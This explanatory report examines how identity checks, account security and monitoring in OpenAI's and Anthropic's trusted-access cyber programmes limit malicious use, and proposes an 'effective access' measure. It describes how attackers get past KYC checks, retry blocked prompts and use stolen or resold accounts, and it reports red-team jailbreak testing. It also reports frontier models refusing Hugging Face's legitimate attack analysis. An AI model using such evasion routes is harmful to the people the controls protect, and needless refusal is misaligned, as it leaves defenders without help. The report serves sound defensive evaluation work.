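# Measuring whether identity checks, account security and monitoring keep malicious hackers away from frontier AI models

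## How providers control access to cyber-capable AI models

Frontier AI models, the most capable systems that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell, can find flaws in software and write exploits, which are code that uses those flaws to break into systems. Both companies block much of this work for ordinary customers but allow more of it through trusted-access programmes, which give verified users cyber capabilities or looser safeguards that ordinary accounts lack. These programmes check users' identities before granting access, use account security to tie the access to the person who passed the checks, and monitor what that person does. Providers use these controls to lower effective access, meaning the amount of harmful use that malicious actors obtain from a model in a given period, through all routes and despite all controls.

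### Why providers check the user as well as the request

Cybersecurity is dual-use because defenders and attackers go through the same steps. A defender has to find a flaw before repairing it, and often has to show that someone could exploit it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code". The request could lead to a patch or a break-in, depending on who owns the code and what the user does with the answer. A model cannot determine either from the request alone.

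A provider that judges only the request therefore has to block many defenders or serve some attackers. Anthropic chose to block on its generally available models, and its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the safeguards on those models as conservative and acknowledges that they stop most cyber work. Many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across frontier models in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Checking the user gives the provider more information. A passport and a company registration do not reveal intent, but they let a provider favour people with a record of security work and identify the user if something goes wrong.

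Anthropic also restricts the model's output. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic argued that risk is highest when a user can steer a model directly. Its Claude Security product runs Mythos 5 over a customer's code and returns findings and suggested patches, but the customer never prompts the model. This lowers the risk from a malicious customer even if Anthropic knows little about them. The product is of little use to penetration testers, who attack a client's systems with permission and need to direct the model.

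### One applicant's path

An independent researcher who looks for flaws in open-source software and wants fewer refusals from OpenAI's models can apply to Daybreak, OpenAI's trusted-access programme. As an individual, she can apply only for the lower of its two tiers, Daybreak Blue. She must be at least 18 and have an eligible paid plan. She must also register two secure sign-in methods, one of them a physical security key, before the identity check will start.

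OpenAI runs that check through Persona, an identity-verification company. The check includes a government ID, a know-your-customer (KYC) check and signals such as the health of the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. KYC, a term from banking, means verifying who an applicant is, and sometimes what they do, before granting access. For organisations, OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a separate process in which Persona sends a "Know Your Business" request and OpenAI then checks eligibility and suitability itself.

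Passing the identity check does not guarantee approval. OpenAI also weighs risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen security more widely, and it decides which tier the applicant gets. Even after approval, the looser safeguards in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, stay off until the user switches them on for a request.

The researcher logs in with a passkey, a cryptographic credential that replaces a password. Her passkey cannot be copied off her physical key, which makes it much harder to steal by phishing, where an attacker tricks someone into entering credentials on a fake page. The account setting that controls how she logs in, Advanced Account Security, also turns off recovery by email and text message, because an attacker who controls her email or phone could otherwise take over her AI account. If she loses her keys, she must use a saved recovery key and wait 48 hours,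 and OpenAI's support staff cannot bypass this process.

Providers then monitor use. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, a news item on DeepLearning.AI's site, describes how OpenAI does this for its GPT-5.6 models. A classifier, which is a model trained to sort text into categories, scans every conversation for material related to biological, chemical or cyber attacks. On two of the three models, a second classifier monitors the model's internal activations. It can pause a suspect answer midway and pass it to a separate reasoning model, which allows or withholds it. A user's behaviour can also trigger an automated review of their other conversations, sometimes followed by a manual review. OpenAI may then suspend or ban the account.

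OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explains that Blue, which is for trusted users, removes the system-level blocks from the model GPT-5.6 Sol but keeps monitoring in place. With fewer blocks to stop requests as they arrive, the provider relies more on noticing misuse afterwards.

Legitimate users can also have their access revoked. The researcher loses her Daybreak approval if she turns off Advanced Account Security or no longer has a qualifying hardware key. She then has to repeat the identity check and may still not regain approval. A count of revoked accounts would therefore mix cases like hers with real attackers.

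### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI started the programme on 5 February 2026 as a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber. In May it announced Daybreak, which CyberScoop described as a cybersecurity initiative with three model tiers, all based on GPT-5.5. The current tiers, Blue and Red, date from 10 August.

Blue reduces refusals on general-purpose models for defensive work such as malware analysis and incident response. Red covers authorised offensive work and adds models that OpenAI has trained specifically for security tasks. Blue users get standard safeguards on OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, where reduced refusals require Red. In August OpenAI described both tiers as open to approved individuals and organisations. By late November individuals could no longer apply for Red, although a few held it as an exception.

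On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of Red customers and rated it "Critical", the highest risk level in its safety framework (International Business Times Australia, *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*). Customers with ordinary Red access need separate approval to use the model. Requests that a customer's software sends to the model through the API must by default come from network addresses on an approved list.

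OpenAI forbids customers to resell Daybreak access or pass it on, with an exception for approved partners. These partners can build Blue or Red into their own products and services, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*. Each partner adds a route to the models whose security depends on the partner's controls as well as OpenAI's.

Reports disagree about when OpenAI's passkey rule took effect, and the reason is that OpenAI introduced it in stages:

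- **1 June 2026.** OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026), published on 30 April, set this date for individual members who used the most capable and permissive cyber models. A software passkey on a phone or laptop was enough.
- **1 September 2026.** In August OpenAI extended the duty to all individual Daybreak accounts and demanded a hardware key. Yubico (2026), which sells such keys, announced on the day that the mandate had begun.
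- **1 October 2026.** OpenAI's help centre now gives this as the date by which existing individual users had to comply to keep their access. An August version of the troubleshooting page had 1 September.

OpenAI most likely gave existing members an extra month. From the start, organisations could instead attest that their single sign-on (one company login for many services) used phishing-resistant authentication. The staggered dates may be useful as natural experiments on account theft.

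OpenAI's identity check has gone wrong at least once. In August, the company disclosed a technical issue in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts and told the holders to apply again. It did not describe the fault or say how many accounts were affected. The holders could have been people OpenAI should have refused, but they could equally have been legitimate users whose checks had never properly finished.

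### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic originally ran two separate programs. Its Cyber Verification Program (CVP) had a single level of access, while Project Glasswing, from April 2026, gave Anthropic's Mythos models to a small group of organisations that secure critical software. On 6 October, Anthropic combined the two programs and created three tiers. The table compares these tiers with OpenAI's, using the requirements listed in both companies' help centres at the start of December 2026.

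| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Main security requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Vulnerability triage, malware analysis, incident response, patch validation | Individuals and organisations | Individuals: Advanced Account Security and a hardware key |
| Daybreak Red | Penetration testing, exploit development, vulnerability research | Organisations | Single sign-on; approved network addresses for API use of GPT-6 Cyber |
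| CVP Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, vulnerability triage and validation | Individuals and organisations | Multi-factor authentication; API keys replaced at least every seven days |
| CVP Red Team Access | Penetration testing, red teaming, exploit development | Organisations, up to 75 users | Phishing-resistant authentication, company-controlled devices, outbound network controls, background checks |
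| CVP Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations, up to 25 users | As for Red Team Access, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |

An individual applying for Defense Access needs a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also supplies its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) asks for evidence that the applicant does offensive security work. A testing firm can cite a recognised accreditation or a recent credit in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and a redacted report or client reference from the past year. Anthropic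 prefers evidence it can check independently in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication for Defense Access and will no longer allow static or long-lived API keys. An API key is a secret string that identifies a customer's software, and anyone who copies it can use it until it expires. Anthropic recommends replacing these keys with Workload Identity Federation, which gives the software short-lived credentials from an identity system the customer already runs. The help page is inconsistent about Red Team Access. In one passage Anthropic asks applicants to attest that they replace API keys every seven days, and in another it requires them to turn API keys off.

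An evaluator should not assume that a control is working everywhere just because every customer has attested to it. Anthropic's console enforces some requirements in software, so a workspace with a disallowed key stays inactive. Other requirements, such as background checks on staff, rest on the customer's word, judging by the published requirements. OpenAI enforces the hardware-key rule on individuals by requiring proof of the key's model at registration, but it has accepted an attestation from organisations.

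The limits on users have a similar gap, because Defense Access has no default limit. On Anthropic's Team plan, Defense Access applies to every user in the organisation, whether or not they do security work. Anthropic counts seats in the two upper tiers, and if an organisation exceeds its limit in the console, every workspace loses access until the number comes down.

Anthropic requires CVP members to let it retain their data to monitor for misuse. This also preserves data that an auditor might later need. Organisations with an existing exemption don't have to allow retention for internal use. OpenAI treats data retention as separate from Daybreak approval.

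Both companies have published tests that give some idea of how much an access tier would help someone who should not have it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, a benchmark of ten multi-stage cyber operations. The model attempted each operation five times under each set of safeguards. Without CVP access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34.

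OpenAI's test measured how often a model answers advanced requests, such as those for exploit chains or ways around authentication. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specialised model in Red, answered 95.0%. The two tests aren't comparable, since Anthropic counted finished operations and OpenAI counted answers. Each company also tested its own safeguards. But in both tests, most of the dangerous capability is available only in the offensive tier, so a malicious applicant gains far more from getting into Red or Red Team Access than into Blue or Defense Access.

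### Google, cloud hosts and the US government

International Business Times Australia reported that Google competes for the same security customers, but did not give the terms of access for Google's models. Google also hosts Anthropic's models. A CVP member who uses Claude through Google Cloud's Agent Platform has to link the project to an Anthropic account and turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model. Amazon's Bedrock service does not yet support human review of automated safety flags, so Anthropic limits CVP there to organisations with a data-retention exemption. OpenAI also sells Daybreak through Bedrock, but makes the approval decision itself.

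The US government is involved in some access decisions. Anthropic works with the government to review every application for Specialized Access. At the government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to officials. OpenAI said that such a process should not become the long-term default.

### Two kinds of error and the base-rate problem

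Any check that sorts applicants can approve someone it should refuse (a false accept) or refuse someone legitimate (a false reject). The false accept rate is the share approved out of all applications the provider should refuse. The false reject rate is the share refused out of all legitimate applications.

Suppose that a provider receives 10,000 applications and that 100 of them, or 1%, come from malicious actors. Suppose also that its false accept rate is 10% and its false reject rate 5%. These numbers are invented, but they give the following result:

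| | Provider approves | Provider refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious applicant | 10 (false accepts) | 90 (correct refusals) |
| Legitimate applicant | 9,405 (correct approvals) | 495 (false rejects) |

The harm from a false accept depends on the tier, as the tests above suggest. False rejects also do harm, because a refused defender goes back to a model that blocks much of the job. Limits that are too tight do similar harm to people who have passed the checks. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, citing TechCrunch, reports that some security researchers complain that the restrictions on Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who download open-weight models and use them with the guardrails removed.

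Deciding who belongs in which row is harder than it looks from the table. An earlier version of Anthropic's help page, from October, listed reasons for refusal that do not depend on malice, including the legal environment an organisation operates in and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. Researchers have to decide before a study whether to count such refusals as errors. If a thief takes over a properly verified researcher's account, account security has failed but the identity check has not, so the thief is not a false accept.

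The example also shows the base-rate problem: when malicious applicants are rare, even a fairly accurate check refuses mostly innocent people. Only 90 of the 585 refused applicants are malicious, about 15%. If *p* is the malicious share of applications, *a* the false accept rate and *r* the false reject rate, the malicious share of refusals is

*p*(1 − *a*) / [*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*r*].

If the error rates stay the same but only one applicant in a thousand is malicious, the figure drops below 2%. A provider that reports thousands of refusals has therefore not shown that it kept out thousands of attackers. The same arithmetic applies to monitoring alerts, where the malicious share of conversations may be even smaller.

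Malicious users are hard to find among approved accounts because they are so rare. In the example, 10 of the 9,415 approved applicants are malicious, or roughly one in 940. An auditor who picked 100 approved accounts at random and investigated each one perfectly would still have about a 90% chance of finding no malicious users.

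## Effective access: the quantity the controls are meant to reduce

Effective access is the amount of harmful use that malicious actors obtain. Suppose a criminal group gets its own verified account and works with it for ten days, while the provider's monitoring blocks four out of every five harmful requests. The group's effective access through that account is what it gets done with the other fifth. If the group also buys a stolen API key, its use of the key counts too. A legitimate researcher's exploit work doesn't count, even if it looks the same in the logs.

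Bans, refusals and benchmark scores are easier for a provider to count than effective access. All are related to it, but any of them can move in the opposite direction.

### Bans, refusals, capability and harm

The number of banned accounts goes up both when a provider gets better at catching attackers and when more attackers arrive. It also doesn't reflect how long each account lasted. A provider that bans 100 malicious accounts has the same ban count whether it takes two days or 20 days to ban each one, but the attackers get 200 account-days of use in the first case and 2,000 in the second.

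Model refusals can also block defenders. *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, a 2026 paper on the release of open-weight models, describes a July attack in which an autonomous agent broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with frontier models behind commercial APIs, but they refused because the requests contained real attack commands and exploit code. The company finished the work on GLM 5.2, a model it could run itself. Counting every blocked cyber request as a success would wrongly include these refusals.

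Capability is what a model can do for someone when nothing blocks them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build working exploits from known flaws. It also reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, which try to get around a model's safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests that got past the model's own refusals therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%, a factor of nearly five. If attackers held the same accounts for the same time and nothing else changed, their unblocked use would fall by the same factor. But a day of unblocked use may be worth more to an attacker with Astra than with Sol, and if it is worth five times as much, the higher value would cancel out the reduction.

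Harm depends on many things besides access. An attacker with full use of a model can still fail because the target has patched its software. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) calculates risk by multiplying the number of actors, the attempts each makes per year, the probability of success and the damage per success. It assumes that attackers have complete access to the model's dangerous capabilities. In discussing its limitations, the paper suggests adding a factor for "capability accessibility", the probability that an actor obtains unrestricted access, which it left out because frontier models were still prone to jailbreaking. Effective access is close to this missing factor, but it measures how much use an attacker gets, not just whether they get in.

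Harm is also very hard to measure. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) adopts an estimate of about $500 billion a year for global cybercrime damage, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The effect of one company's identity check would be too small to detect in a figure that uncertain.

### Building the formula

Consider first the malicious actors who apply for their own accounts. Let *f* be the false accept rate. An applicant who is turned down may be able to apply again. If the tries are independent, the probability that all *k* of them fail is (1 − *f*)ᵏ, and the probability of getting an account is

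1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ.

With a 5% false accept rate, a malicious applicant has a 14% chance of being accepted within three tries, 40% within ten and 64% within 20. Evaluators therefore need providers to publish how often a refused person can reapply, as well as the error rate per application.

Multiplying this probability by the number of malicious applicants gives the expected number of accounts they obtain. Multiplying that by the average dwell time, the time from a malicious actor's first use of an account to the last, gives account-days. Only part of the harmful use on those days gets past the monitoring, so the last step is to multiply by the share that the provider does not block. Other routes need the same calculation, with stolen accounts or resold access in place of approved applications. For each type of actor, such as novices, criminal groups and states:

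**effective access = the sum, over all routes, of accounts obtained × dwell time × share of harmful use not blocked.**

The total across actor types is measured in unblocked account-days. Ten unblocked account-days could be ten days with no blocking or 50 days on which monitoring blocked 80% of the harmful use. Monitoring enters the formula twice, because it blocks individual requests and leads to bans that shorten the dwell time. An evaluator has to avoid counting the same effect in both places.

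### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. In one year, 1,000 malicious applicants try three times each to get an account, and the false accept rate is 5%. They obtain about 143 accounts (142.6 before rounding) and keep each for ten days. Malicious actors also get 600 account-days from stolen accounts and 900 from resold access. Monitoring blocks 80% of harmful use on every route.

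| Route | Account-days | Unblocked account-days |
|---|---|---|
| Own verified accounts | 1,426 | 285 |
| Stolen accounts | 600 | 120 |
| Resold access | 900 | 180 |
| **Total** | **2,926** | **585** |

Suppose the provider buys a better identity check that halves the false accept rate to 2.5%. The applicants get 73 accounts instead of 143, and the total falls by about 24%, to 446. The total doesn't fall by half because the check doesn't affect stolen or resold access, which makes up just over half of it. The next table compares this with some other changes to the same example.

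| Change | Unblocked account-days left | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the false accept rate | 446 | 24% |
| Allow only one application per person | 400 | 32% |
| Eliminate false accepts entirely | 300 | 49% |
| Raise the share that monitoring blocks from 80% to 90% | 293 | 50% |

In this example, a limit on repeat applications reduces effective access more than an identity check that is twice as accurate, and even a perfect identity check leaves half of the access in place. Monitoring looks effective because the example applies it equally to every route. In practice it may work less well on a stolen account, where the attacker's requests are mixed with the owner's legitimate work. The table also assumes that attackers who lose one route don't move to another.

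### Retries are rarely independent

The retry formula treats each application as independent, but the same check will probably give the same result on the same documents. At the extreme, 5% of malicious applicants would pass every time and the rest never would, so three tries would yield only 50 accounts and total effective access would be 400. But applicants may learn from a refusal. If their chance of approval rises from 5% to 10% and then 20%, they get 316 accounts and the total is 932. An average false accept rate can't distinguish between these cases, so a provider would have to track individual applicants across attempts.

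Attackers can also retry a blocked prompt, so blocking 80% of requests may prevent much less than 80% of the work. In Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 5.5 under Defense Access, four of 50 attempts at a cyber operation succeeded, or 8%. If attempts were independent, someone who made ten would have a 57% chance of at least one success. But the four successes may have come from the easiest operations, in which case retrying the harder ones would gain little. A ban after the second or third attempt would also lower the attacker's chance of success.

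### Layers that fail together

Providers use several layers of control because they expect one to catch what another misses. If the layers fail independently, the probability that an attack gets past all of them is the product of their individual miss probabilities (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much this result depends on independence. Ten layers that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent. If they always fail in the same cases, the probability is 10%, the same as with a single layer. Dung and Mai were writing about techniques for making AI systems safe, but the same arithmetic applies to access controls.

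Evidence from AI safeguards suggests that failures overlap. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier experiment on jailbreak defences in which failures were positively correlated in all 15 measurable pairs of layers, mostly because some attacks were harder for every layer to stop. Layers built on similar AI models may also share blind spots, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues for software security. A document check and a conversation classifier have less in common than two classifiers do, so their technical faults may well be less correlated.

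But the person trying to get past them is the same. An attacker with the money and skill to defeat an identity check is probably also better than average at avoiding detection afterwards. Suppose that, of the 1,000 applicants in the example, 900 are novices and 100 are skilled:

| | Novices | Skilled applicants | Average over all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False accept rate | 2% | 32% | 5% |
| Share of harmful use not blocked | 15% | 65% | 20% |

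The averages are the same as before, but after three tries each, the novices hold about 53 accounts and the skilled applicants about 69. At ten days per account, the two groups together get 525 unblocked account-days from this route, compared with 285 in the simpler calculation. The skilled applicants get 85% of the 525, though they are only a tenth of all applicants.

The formula still works if the evaluator measures each stage among the people who got through the stage before. In this version of the example, monitoring fails to block about 43% of harmful use by people who passed the identity check, so the evaluator multiplies by 43%. Murray and colleagues similarly ask experts how likely each step of a cyberattack is to succeed if the previous one did. An evaluator who combines a false accept rate from one study with a monitoring result from another, with different people playing the attacker,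 doesn't have that figure and will probably underestimate skilled attackers' access.

### What an account-day is worth

Account-days measure time, but some actors do far more in a day than others. One may ask a few questions about malware, while another runs many agents at once against targets it has already studied. The providers' own tests suggest that the access tier matters too. An evaluator could weight each account-day by actor type and access tier, but would need evidence for the weights.

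That evidence is weak. Murray and colleagues modelled nine attack scenarios, with attackers ranging from amateurs to the most capable states. They estimated that AI with late-2025 capabilities would cause the largest proportional increase in risk for phishing by amateurs, but they found no consistent pattern of AI helping weaker or stronger attackers more. Human experts supplied the estimates for only one scenario. For the others, the researchers used a language model to simulate several experts, and they advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. Until better estimates exist, it seems safer to publish unweighted account-days for each actor type and tier than to combine them using poorly supported weights.

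### The misuse-safeguards safety case

The closest published model to the formula above is in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025). A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Several of Clymer's colleagues on the paper work at the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests AI models. According to the institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the aim was to connect tests of safeguards to decisions about deployment. The model does this using the attacker's time.

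In their method, experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need. A red team, people the developer pays to attack its safeguards, then tries to get the model to fulfil these requests. Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as an answer from the model without safeguards. Plotting requests fulfilled against hours spent evading safeguards gives a curve for each member of the red team.

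Clymer and colleagues test bans separately, because testers who kept losing their accounts would spend less time looking for jailbreaks. In the main test, the system notifies testers when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their recorded time. To set the penalty, a second red team looks for ways around the KYC check, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods the team can't use.

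The last step turns time into risk. Let *Q* be the number of requests a novice makes per day, *E*(*r*) the extra time needed to evade safeguards for *r* requests, and *p* the probability of success after a given time. Then

*p*(with safeguards, after *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days) = *p*(without safeguards, after *r*/*Q* days).

Safeguards make an attacker take longer to reach the same chance of success. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a novice needs 100 requests at five a day, and that these 20 days of work give a 10% chance of success. If jailbreaking adds 18 days and each of four bans adds three, the same 10% chance takes 50 days, and some novices will give up before then. Clymer and colleagues combine this slower curve of success over time with an estimate of how long novices are willing to persist, then multiply by the number of attempts per year and the damage per success. They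 subtract the harm that would occur without the AI system to get the added risk.

This approach captures deterrence, which the account-day formula leaves out. If each application takes one day and the tries are independent, an attacker needs 1/*f* applications on average to get an account, where *f* is the false accept rate. At a 5% rate, a banned attacker therefore needs about 20 days to get another account, and halving the rate raises that to 40. The worked example assumed that 1,000 people kept applying no matter how hard it became, so the 24% reduction may be too low.

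It could also be too high, because a ban delays an attacker only for as long as the easiest way back in takes. If an attacker can get resold access in two days, a ban delays them by two days at either false accept rate. Clymer and colleagues' separate test of bans could detect this, but only if the red team is free to try routes other than the official sign-up process. The account-day formula lists every route, which helps an evaluator notice when one hasn't been tested.

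Some evidence suggests that evasion effort can be measured. The AI Security Institute found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request.

The safety case covers only novices, whom Clymer and colleagues define as individuals with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and only attempts that last more than two weeks. They assume that attempts are independent, that a fixed number occur each year and that AI affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. They acknowledge that some of their six assumptions are false, though they think a developer can choose values that err on the side of overstating risk. They also say they are using a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

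Cyberattacks raise a further difficulty. The equations refer to "synthesis" attempts and parts of the argument to pathogens, so the example seems to be about a biological threat, where an attacker may need months. In one simulation, risk crossed the developer's threshold three months after the release of a universal jailbreak, which works on any request, so a developer that responded within a month would have been in time. Clymer and colleagues accept that their argument is hard to make where a few requests can do serious damage or harm follows quickly, and both can be true of a working exploit.

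### Models published in 2026

Anterola and colleagues account for access in their calculation of expected harm with an "exposure scalar", which is the AI-enabled harm under a given release condition relative to the harm under public API access. The scalar is 1 for public API access, lower for restricted access, and can be higher for open weights. Effective access offers a way to estimate it. If malicious actors obtained 585 unblocked account-days under a trusted-access programme and would have obtained 5,850 under public access, the scalar would be about 0.1, assuming the same kinds of actor gained access and did equal damage per day in both cases. Anterola and colleagues had no such data. They describe their scalars as their own illustrative assumptions and say their sources are weakest on how well release conditions work.

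*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes a rule for how widely a developer may release a model. It treats capability and access as separate variables. Risk depends partly on the strength of the developer's controls, including identity checks, logging, revocation and patching, which get weaker as access gets broader. The developer may broaden access only as long as risk stays below a limit that a regulator sets. To apply this rule, the regulator would need to know how much protection the controls provide at each breadth of access, which measurements of effective access would show.

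*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026), a study of AI assistants for biology, examines the related problem of which layer of safeguards produces the effect. In two set-ups that used Anthropic's Claude Opus, the complete system appeared to separate harmful from harmless requests. But once the researchers accounted for the provider's own safeguards, the additional safeguard changed the result by −4.3 percentage points in one set-up and zero in the other. An identity check could similarly look effective if monitoring would have stopped the same people anyway. Comparing effective access with and without the check would show whether this is the case.

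### Rare users who could do the most damage

One objection to effective access is that a single total hides the users who matter most. Suppose the 585 account-days in the example consist of 300 for novices, 270 for criminal groups and 15 for a state-backed group. A control that halves the novices' access lowers the total by 26% but leaves the state-backed group's access unchanged. If that group could shut down a power grid, the reduction may hardly matter. Murray and colleagues point to a similar weakness in their own expected-harm figures. Damage per attack probably has a fat tail, meaning that rare catastrophes account for a large part of the expected harm, and decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a given amount.

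Reporting effective access by actor type answers most of the objection, because the state-backed group's 15 account-days would then appear on their own line, where readers could see that they hadn't fallen. But providers often won't know who is behind an account, and more capable actors are likely to be better at looking like someone else. The numbers for states will also be so small that one newly discovered account could double the estimate.

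For the most dangerous actors, the probability that at least one gains access is therefore more useful than the number of account-days. The retry formula also gives this probability. If 20 capable groups each have an independent 5% chance of gaining access during a year, the probability that at least one succeeds is 64%. If they all depend on the same weakness, the probability is only 5%, but if one group gains access, all 20 do.

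A provider would still have to decide how much access by each type of actor it can tolerate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) recommends that companies set thresholds for "key control indicators", which are measurable proxies for how well a safeguard works, and justify those thresholds by a stated limit on risk. Effective access by actor type could be one of these indicators. But all 12 companies the paper assessed scored below 25% on defining the risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them.

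## False acceptance in identity checks

The single false accept rate in the formula for effective access covers three different mistakes. A provider may accept a false identity, for example because the applicant sent a forged driving licence. It may accept a real identity from someone who stole it or borrowed it with the owner's consent. Or it may correctly identify an applicant who plans to attack other people's systems and still give them access.

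An evaluator has to measure these mistakes separately because different checks catch different mistakes. Most of the test results below are for document and face checks, which can catch false identities and some stolen ones but can't show what an applicant intends to do.

### What document and face checks can catch

*Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) divides a remote identity check into three parts. Software first examines a photo of the applicant's identity document for signs of forgery. Face-matching software then compares a selfie with the photo on the document. A liveness check, or presentation attack detection, looks for signs that the camera is pointed at a printed photo, a screen or a mask instead of a live person.

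| What the applicant uses | Document check | Face and liveness checks |
|---|---|---|
| A false identity | Can catch it | Add little if the photo shows the applicant |
| A stolen identity | Passes it if the document is genuine | Can catch it |
| An identity lent by its owner | Passes it | Pass it if the owner takes part |
| Their own identity, with malicious aims | Passes it | Pass it |

Each kind of fraud faces at most one serious obstacle. Multiplying the error rates of the three parts would therefore be wrong, because it assumes that every attacker has to beat all three.

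The standard definitions reflect this division. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for secure sign-in, defines the document false accept rate in its *Document Authenticity Verification Requirements* (2022) as the proportion of checks involving document fraud that wrongly confirm the document as genuine. This rate excludes people who present stolen but genuine passports, so a vendor could truthfully report a rate of zero for a system that approves all of them.

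A provider can buy a much better document check and hardly change who gets in. As an invented example, suppose that 100 malicious people apply: 40 with forged documents, 20 with stolen identities, 20 with borrowed ones and 20 under their own names. The document check stops 95% of the forgers, and the face and liveness checks stop 90% of those using stolen identities. Two people from each of these groups get through, along with all 40 who borrowed an identity or used their own, so the false accept rate is 44%. If the document check missed half as many forgeries, the rate would fall only to 43%.

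To catch malicious applicants who use their own names, a provider needs evidence about what they do. Anthropic's requests for client references and accreditations serve this purpose. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes that researchers who want to use AI protein-design tools apply through their university or employer, which would confirm their role and vouch for the intended use. The company hosting the tool would accept requests only from institutions it trusts, refuse anyone on government exclusion lists and compare later use with the declared purpose. An institution that kept vouching for the wrong people could lose access.

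This would give institutions a reason to check carefully. But exclusion lists contain only people a government has already identified, and Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that an institution sees little of what its researchers later do with a model. Vouching would have its own false accept rate, which someone would need to measure.

### Government trials of document checks

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has run two rounds of tests on commercial identity checks. In the first, it tested 12 document-checking systems on 1,000 genuine state ID cards and 1,000 fakes, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*. DHS didn't release the detailed results, but it recommended choosing systems with error rates below 10%.

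In the second round, the 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally, DHS tested seven systems on ID documents from Maryland and California and on fraudulent documents obtained with help from a Homeland Security Investigations laboratory. Five of the seven accepted more of the fraudulent documents than DHS's threshold allowed, and four rejected too many genuine ones, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*.

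DHS kept the vendors anonymous, but Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* reports that two of them identified themselves. Microblink's system accepted 0.88% of the fraudulent documents and rejected 3.15% of the genuine ones. Incode's accepted 13.79% of the fraudulent documents but rejected only 0.6% of the genuine ones. An attacker who made three independent attempts with documents like those in the test would have about a 3% chance of getting past Microblink's system and a 36% chance of getting past Incode's.

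Vendors can usually accept fewer fakes by rejecting more genuine documents, or the reverse, and the difference between Microblink and Incode may partly reflect this choice. But a system that rejects many genuine documents doesn't necessarily stop fakes. One anonymous system rejected more than 97% of the genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of the fakes, so a fake was more likely to pass than a real ID.

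The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for US agencies, finalised the identity-proofing volume of its *Digital Identity Guidelines* in July 2025. The volume sets requirements for three levels of confidence in a person's identity. Biometric Update reports that the guidelines incorporate a Department of Homeland Security recommendation to keep error rates below 10%. That limit is loose for a provider worried about determined attackers, because a system that just met it would accept about one forged document in ten, and an attacker with three independent tries would succeed about 27% of the time.

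These trials are the best public evidence on document checks because DHS, rather than the vendors, supplied the documents and scored the answers. However, the results apply only to cards from a few US states. In the first round, DHS found that performance varied with the state that issued the card and the phone that photographed it. An AI provider with applicants in many countries would need separate tests for those countries' documents. The results also don't show how well OpenAI's checks work, since none of Biometric Update's reports on the trials mentions Persona, the company that runs OpenAI's checks.

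### Impostors who resemble their victims

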